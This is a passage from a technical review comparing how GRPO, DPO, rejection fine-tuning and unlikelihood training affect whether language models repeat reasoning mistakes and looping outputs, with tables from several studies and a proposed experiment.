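On the puzzles, the models did not improve with penalties alone, while correct samples alone produced more than half of the full gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties work only if the model already has the relevant ability, which they measure by pass@k before training. Llama's result in mathematics fits this conclusion less well. They class Llama on mathematics as a weak combination of model and task, yet penalties did slightly better there than correct samples, although all the gains were small.

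The variance of the updates may explain the pattern. Real solutions can be worded in so many ways that any one wording is rare, and the variance of an update is then roughly proportional to the share of samples it uses. At a success rate of 1.5%, an update from incorrect samples alone has about 66 times the variance of one from correct samples alone. At 63%, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started on MATH, the ratio is about 0.6. Intuitively, this is because a rare success shows the model exactly what to do, while one more failure among thousands rules out almost nothing. The calculation assumes separate logits, and none of the experiments tests it directly.

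In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues found problems with both extremes, using three models:

- *Qwen2.5-Math-7B* improved with either kind of sample, but less than with both. Penalties alone kept pass@32 about level with DAPO instead of raising it.
- *Qwen3-8B-Base*, trained on correct samples only, learned to guess an answer without working it out. Trained on incorrect samples only, it made no steady progress and sometimes wrote garbled text.
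- *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, which already wrote long reasoning, got worse with either kind alone and improved only with both.

So the result that made penalties look sufficient holds best for the family of models on which Zhu and colleagues found it.

Reusing samples may have contributed to the damage. Tang and colleagues describe their setup as off-policy, and their batch sizes imply 16 updates per batch, compared with 4 for Zhu and colleagues. Arnal and colleagues' analysis suggests that penalties become more dangerous as samples get older. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B was not similarly damaged in the same setup, so reuse can't be the only cause, and nobody varied it separately.

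Tang and colleagues also varied the weights of correct and incorrect samples when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio of the weights mattered more than their absolute size, and giving correct samples half the weight of incorrect ones worked best on validation problems. Zhu and colleagues' scheme, which gives correct samples reduced weight, did better than DAPO on all three models, by 0.8 to 1.2 points on average over five tests. These averages are all somewhat inflated, because Tang and colleagues used the same five tests to pick each method's best checkpoint. The results still support giving incorrect samples more weight, provided that some correct ones remain.

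### Rejection fine-tuning compared with GRPO

Xiong and colleagues asked how much GRPO gains over training on correct samples alone. Their main baseline, RAFT, repeats rejection fine-tuning. In each round, the model makes four attempts at each of 1,024 problems and trains on the correct ones. RAFT++ adds GRPO's clipping and a correction for samples generated by a slightly earlier version of the model. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

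| Training | Incorrect samples | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | Ignores | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | Ignores | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | Penalises | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Penalises, except in all-wrong groups | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | Penalises, except in all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct samples but uses the same clipping and correction as GRPO, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 points on Llama. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the quick fall in entropy when a model trains only on correct samples.

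Plain REINFORCE did worse than GRPO even though it used more of the incorrect samples. Xiong and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and traced most of the difference to prompts on which every attempt failed. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, REINFORCE penalises all the attempts at such a prompt, although none of them shows what a correct solution looks like. GRPO skips these prompts automatically. Dividing by the standard deviation, which distinguishes GRPO from ordinary REINFORCE with a baseline, made little difference. Reinforce-Rej, which removes prompts whose attempts are all correct or all incorrect, matched GRPO without this division.

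Zhu and colleagues did penalise groups in which every sample was wrong, apparently without harm. Their model solved most MATH problems at least some of the time, so such groups must have been fairly uncommon. But Xiong and colleagues drew their training problems from a much wider collection that goes up to international olympiad level.

Xiong and colleagues measured only average accuracy, but in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, training on correct samples had its weakest results on pass@k. RAFT++ may therefore have reduced the variety of the model's solutions more than average accuracy can show. Xiong and colleagues suggest that incorrect samples add so little because a wrong final answer is too coarse a signal for penalising an entire solution.

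### Penalising answers that are partly correct

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, directly examined how those penalties affect correct solutions. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in some of eight attempts and incorrectly in the others. For each question, they made a single GRPO update on that question alone, measured how much the log-probability of the correct attempts had changed, and then restored the original model.

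For some questions, the likelihood of the correct attempts barely rose, and for others it fell. This is the likelihood displacement seen with DPO, and it occurred even though the model had generated all the attempts itself. When Deng and colleagues repeated the update without the penalties on incorrect attempts, the likelihood of many of the same correct attempts rose several times as much. For a few it rose less, so the penalties sometimes helped.

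The smallest gains came on questions where the incorrect attempts were nearly right. In one attempt to count the odd primes below 30, the model listed the primes correctly, listed the odd numbers and explained that the answer was the set of odd primes, but then left 29 off the final list and counted 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalises every token of this attempt equally, including the reasoning it shares with correct attempts. Another attempt had the right answer in the wrong format.

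Their remedy, NTHR, is related to Razin and colleagues' CHES score but works on individual tokens. For each token in an incorrect attempt, it uses the similarity of the model's hidden embeddings to estimate how much penalizing that token would lower the probability of the correct attempts in the same group. Tokens that score above a threshold get a smaller penalty. These tokens are often sound parts of the reasoning, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection" in the example. In the single-update test, removing the penalty on these tokens raised the probability of the correct attempts more than GRPO did on every question. It also raised that probability more than removing the penalty on the same number of random tokens.

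The effect on accuracy is less certain. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests after full training on MATH.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO without penalties | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 11.7 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 27.0 | – | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.9 | – | 36.3 |

Removing all the penalties lowered the average score by 1.3 points, even though it had often raised the probability of correct attempts more in the single-update test. Softening selected penalties raised the average by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But each test counts equally in these averages, and the models gave only one answer per problem. One extra AIME problem accounts for most of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and five extra problems on a 40-question competition test account for all of the gain on Qwen2.5-3B. The single-update evidence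 that whole-answer penalties hold back correct solutions is therefore much stronger than the benchmark evidence that NTHR fixes the problem.

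## Whether trained models repeat the same mistakes

Accuracy scores like those for NTHR count right answers and don't record which mistakes a model has stopped making. A model can solve more problems after training and still make its old mistakes on the rest. "Repeating a mistake" can also mean several things. In the egg problem, the shop has 24 eggs, 3 break, and the model adds them instead of subtracting:

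- *Same problem*: After training, the model fails the egg problem again.
- *Same kind of error*: On a new problem about a café with broken plates, the model again adds a number it should subtract.
- *Same loop*: Within one solution, the model writes "So there are 27 eggs for sale" over and over until it reaches its length limit.

Researchers can measure how often a model fails the same problem by giving it many attempts before and after training. One attempt is not enough, because a model that solves a problem half the time will often fail it by chance. A stricter count would include only attempts that repeat the original error. If the trained model now computes 24 − 6 = 18 on the egg problem, it has failed again but made a different mistake.

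Measuring whether a model repeats the same kind of error requires a person or a language model to classify its errors on new problems, and the result depends on what the count is divided by. Suppose a model makes 100 calculation errors and 100 misreadings in 1,000 attempts, and after training it makes 20 calculation errors and 60 misreadings in the same number of attempts. Misreadings have fallen by 40%, but their share of all errors has risen from 50% to 75%. Someone who looked only at the share could wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at reading problems. Counting errors over a fixed number of attempts, as in the error counts for RISE, avoids this problem.

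Loops are the easiest to measure, because a program can find repeated text without knowing the right answer.

### The same physics problems before and after training

In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory*, Woodward, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied both the kinds of error models made and their failures on the same problems. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 1,000 artificial problems in quantum field theory, the branch of physics that describes particles and forces. They trained one copy with GRPO, using 32 attempts per problem.

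The other copy learned through SFT on 3,761 correct reasoning traces from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. That model attempted each problem five times, and a program tested its answers.

The researchers then gave the untrained model and both trained copies 100 attempts at each of 80 problems held out of the training data. For each method, they analysed errors on the 20 problems with the most improvement. Ten problems appeared on both lists, so each model made 1,000 attempts at the shared problems. The untrained model got 721 of these wrong, the reinforcement learning copy 240, and the SFT copy 214.

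The 67% and 70% reductions overstate the typical effect because Woodward and colleagues picked the problems that had improved most. Over all 80 problems, the share of wrong attempts fell from 60.6% to 45.9% with reinforcement learning (a 24% reduction) and to 41.6% with SFT (a 31% reduction). None of these problems was in the training data, so the results don't show whether a model repeats a mistake after training on its correction.

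The language model gpt-oss-120B compared each wrong attempt with a reference solution and listed the attempt's major errors. Factual errors were misremembered physics, misreadings of the problem and contradictions of the attempt's own earlier results. Mathematical errors included wrong signs and missing factors. The totals in the table are estimates from the published rates.

| Ten shared problems | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
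|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attempts out of 1,000 | 721 | 240 | 214 |
| Factual errors per wrong attempt | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Mathematical errors per wrong attempt | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Factual errors in total, about | 400 | 70 | 70 |
| Mathematical errors in total, about | 360 | 150 | 130 |

After training, mathematical errors became more common per wrong attempt, but their total fell by more than half. Factual errors fell by more than 80%, which left mathematical errors as the most common kind. Woodward and colleagues point out that the remaining failures came mostly from harder problems, so the higher rate per wrong attempt doesn't mean training made the model worse at algebra.

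Classifying errors is not very reliable. In the same 52 wrong attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 16 factual errors and gpt-oss-120B found 26. But the drop in factual errors is much larger than this disagreement, and the same classifier labeled the attempts before and after training.

The analysis also removed abandoned lines of reasoning before classifying errors, so it didn't count mistakes that the model noticed and fixed. A model could improve either by making fewer mistakes or by catching more of them. The SFT copy used explicit corrections such as "Wait, no" 14.4 times per trace, down from 24.2 before training, so it probably didn't improve by catching more mistakes.

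Reinforcement learning barely changed the overall number of corrections (23.9 per trace), but in successful attempts the number rose from 12.9 to 20.6. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model now corrects itself more on problems it can solve. The rise could also be because the model now solves some harder problems, on which it already corrected itself more often.

SFT had a small advantage on the artificial problems, but reinforcement learning did better on 480 problems adapted from textbooks and other teaching materials. Accuracy on the adapted problems rose from 8.8% to 14.4% with reinforcement learning and to 10.1% with SFT. The methods differed both in whether they used incorrect solutions and in where their correct ones came from, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of penalising mistakes.

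### Penalising loops

*Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training penalty for repetition, a common failure of greedy decoding (always taking the likeliest token). In one example, a model listing the languages in a song wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times in a row. Each repeat can make the next one more likely.

The unlikelihood loss at position $t$ is

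$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_t}\log\big(1-\pi_\theta(c\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of tokens to avoid. In the version for fine-tuning, the model writes a continuation of some text, and training penalises each token that belongs to a repeated sequence. About half of the updates use this loss. The others use ordinary training on human text, so that the model keeps learning what to write instead.

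For a single unwanted token with probability $p$, the unlikelihood loss pushes the token's logit down by $p$, while a plain penalty on the log-probability pushes it down by $1-p$. At a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.9 under the unlikelihood loss and 0.1 under the plain penalty. At 0.01, the pushes are 0.01 and 0.99. The tokens in a loop are usually very likely, so the unlikelihood loss acts strongly on them. Its weak push on rare tokens also avoids much of the squeezing that Ren and Sutherland described.

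To measure repetition, Welleck and colleagues calculate the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that are duplicates:

$$\text{seq-rep-4}=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct four-word sequences}}{\text{total number of four-word sequences}}$$

A text of 100 words has 97 four-word sequences. If it is a sentence of ten different words repeated ten times, only 10 of these sequences are distinct, and the score is 0.90.

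GPT-2's repetition score was 0.506 before fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles lowered it to 0.460, while fine-tuning with the unlikelihood loss lowered it to 0.042. Human text scored 0.005. Training further on good text barely reduced the repetition, so the large drop must come from the loss's penalty or from training on the model's own continuations.

The penalty reduced repetition even when it was less precise. In an experiment on another model, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 10% of the tokens in the model's continuations, whether or not they were repeats. The repetition score fell from 0.429 to 0.253, compared with 0.130 when they penalised actual repeats.

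Repetition also depends on how the model chooses tokens. Welleck and colleagues trained a model from scratch without the penalty, and its repetition score was 0.442 with greedy decoding but about 0.015 with random sampling from the more likely tokens. A low rate of loops can therefore come from the sampling settings as much as from training.

### DPO on looping transcriptions

In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used DPO to reduce looping in models that transcribe images of documents. They first used SFT to train five models on pages mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. To build preference pairs, they collected transcriptions of each page from four of the trained models, added a reference transcription, and had a large model score them all. They used looping outputs as the rejected examples wherever possible, and had 49,170 pairs after filtering.

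They tested the models on 496 other pages and counted an output as a loop if it reached the length limit and contained repeated text. The table shows the percentage of pages with loops. The last column gives the number of pages with loops after SFT and after DPO.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Pages with loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41 | 1.01 | 0.40 | 5 → 2 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62 | 1.61 | 0.20 | 8 → 1 |
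| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 8 → 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60 | 3.23 | 1.41 | 16 → 7 |
| gemma-3-4b | 33.96 | 16.13 | 4.03 | 80 → 20 |

Cardoso and colleagues report an average reduction of 59.4% from DPO. They calculated this with a rate of 0.60% for olmOCR-2-7B after DPO, but their main results list 0.40%, which would make the average 63.3%. Both averages give a drop from 5 pages to 2, which could easily be chance, the same weight as a drop from 80 to 20, which is far too large to be chance.

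SFT did not always reduce looping. It increased the number of looping pages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 3 to 16, and DPO reversed only part of this increase. DPO also lowered that model's transcription score from 0.819 to 0.793 (out of 1). The other four models' scores stayed about the same or rose slightly.

The main comparison doesn't include a model that received extra SFT in place of DPO. The DPO models trained for another three to five passes through the pairs, and many of the chosen outputs were good transcriptions, so some of the improvement could come from the additional training on good transcriptions. In Ganguly and colleagues' control, further SFT matched DPO's gain in pass^4. But Welleck and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning hardly reduced loops, which makes it more plausible that the rejected examples contributed here.

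Cardoso and colleagues say they kept the test pages separate from model selection, but elsewhere they say they used benchmark performance to help choose the DPO settings. If both statements refer to the same benchmark, the smallest numbers of loops are probably somewhat too low.

### When an agent meets an old mistake again

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, tested more directly whether a correction lasts. Their method, Self-Direction, works as follows:

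1. An agent attempts a task and fails.
2. It reviews the failed run and writes up to 24 short examples of what to do instead.
3. The system trains an adapter on these examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can be switched on or off.
4. The agent tries the task again with the adapter on. If it still fails, it makes one more attempt with the adapter off.
5. The system stores the adapter and can use it again on the same task or a similar one.

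The original model's weights never change. Each adapter adds new weights equal to about 0.02% of the model's size, and these affect the agent's behavior only while the adapter is on. The training examples describe corrected behavior, so this training is closer to SFT than to DPO.

To test whether corrections last, Kansal and colleagues collected 185 research, computer-terminal and office tasks that a Qwen agent had failed. They gave the agent each task three more times, with up to two full attempts each time, and compared the agent using Self-Direction with the same agent simply retrying.

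"Mistakes avoided" is the share of the 185 tasks that the agent solved at every encounter so far. "Corrections preserved" is the share of tasks solved at the first encounter that the agent also solved at every later one. The table gives the number of tasks behind each percentage.

| Result | Retrying | Self-Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first encounter | 42 | 52 |
| Solved at the first two encounters | 22 | 40 |
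| Solved at all three encounters | 18 | 35 |
| Mistakes avoided over three encounters | 9.7% | 18.9% |
| Corrections preserved over three encounters | 42.9% | 67.3% |

The second measure distinguishes a lasting correction from a lucky retry. An agent that simply retried solved 42 tasks at the first encounter but only 18 of them consistently. Self-Direction nearly doubled that number, but the agent still failed 150 of the 185 tasks at least once. Most of the improvement came from the research tasks, where the number solved consistently rose from 7 to 20, compared with a rise from 6 to 7 on the terminal tasks.

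These measures record whether the agent failed the task, not whether it repeated the same mistake. In normal use, the unchanged model makes the first attempt at every task, and the system turns on an adapter only after that attempt fails. The original mistake can therefore happen again every time. The agent gets better at recovering from it, provided it receives a signal that it has failed.

Kansal and colleagues trained 28 adapters on failures from the easiest research tasks and tried them on 86 harder ones. The agent solved 44 tasks with the adapters, compared with 35 on its first attempts alone and 37 with a plain second attempt. This suggests that corrections can carry over to new problems, though the experiment doesn't show which errors disappeared.

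Storing lessons permanently in a single shared adapter worked less well than storing them in separate ones, and using the wrong adapter made the agent worse than the original model. Ordinary SFT and DPO put all their corrections into the same weights, so they may have the same problem as the shared adapter.

### Whether training removes a behavior or suppresses it

If training makes a mistake rare, the model may have lost the tendency to make it, or the tendency may remain but be inactive. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined this for toxic language. They trained GPT-2 medium, a small early model, with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The model's average toxicity score on prompts likely to produce insults or swearing fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

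Lee and colleagues then looked inside the model's feed-forward layers. Each unit there has key weights, which determine how strongly the current text activates it, and value weights, which determine which words it makes more likely. They found units whose value weights promoted insults and swear words. DPO had barely changed those weights, but the units were now less active because small changes across earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the patterns that activated them.

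To test whether the model could still produce toxic text after DPO, researchers multiplied the keys of just seven toxic units by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, while the model predicted ordinary text equally well, so DPO had suppressed the behavior without removing it.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested part of this explanation on several models. The researchers set the toxic units in each pre-DPO model to their post-DPO activity levels. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the reduction must come from changes elsewhere. The result weakens the claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activity of those units, but not the finding that a small change can bring the behavior back.

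Results from Welleck and colleagues also suggest that a penalty can stop a behavior without removing what leads to it. They gave GPT-2 human-written text and checked how often its top prediction for the next word wrongly repeated a recent word. This happened for 30.6% of predictions before training and 31.7% after unlikelihood training, so GPT-2 seems to have kept its tendency to predict recent words even though the training had almost eliminated loops in the text it generated.

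Training without penalties may also suppress a behavior rather than remove it. Lee and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that ordinary fine-tuning on artificial tasks only added a "wrapper" in a model's last layers. Lee and colleagues did not train a model by SFT on the harmless continuations alone, so their experiment can't show whether imitation would have removed more of the behavior than DPO did.

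It is also unclear how far these findings apply to reasoning mistakes. Swear words form a small, recognizable set, and a few units can promote them. A missed subtraction can come from misreading the problem, forgetting a number or choosing the wrong method, so there may be no comparable group of units that would cause it if switched back on.

### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares SFT and DPO directly on how often a model repeats the same error. Woodward and colleagues compare SFT with reinforcement learning, and Kansal and colleagues compare adapters with retrying. Cardoso and colleagues come closest, but they study loops and add DPO after SFT.

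A direct test could start with one model and a set of mistakes it regularly makes. One copy would train by SFT on the corrected solutions, and another by DPO on the same corrections paired with the mistakes, using the same amount of computation. A third copy could train by SFT on unrelated correct solutions to show the effect of practice alone. The researchers would then have each copy attempt every problem many times, and count how often it makes the exact mistakes on the original problems and the same kinds of mistake on new ones.

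Modest differences are easy to miss with few attempts. If a mistake remained in 30% of attempts after one training method and 20% after the other, detecting the difference reliably would take about 290 independent attempts per model. Repeated attempts at the same problem are not fully independent, so a real experiment would need more attempts, spread over many problems.
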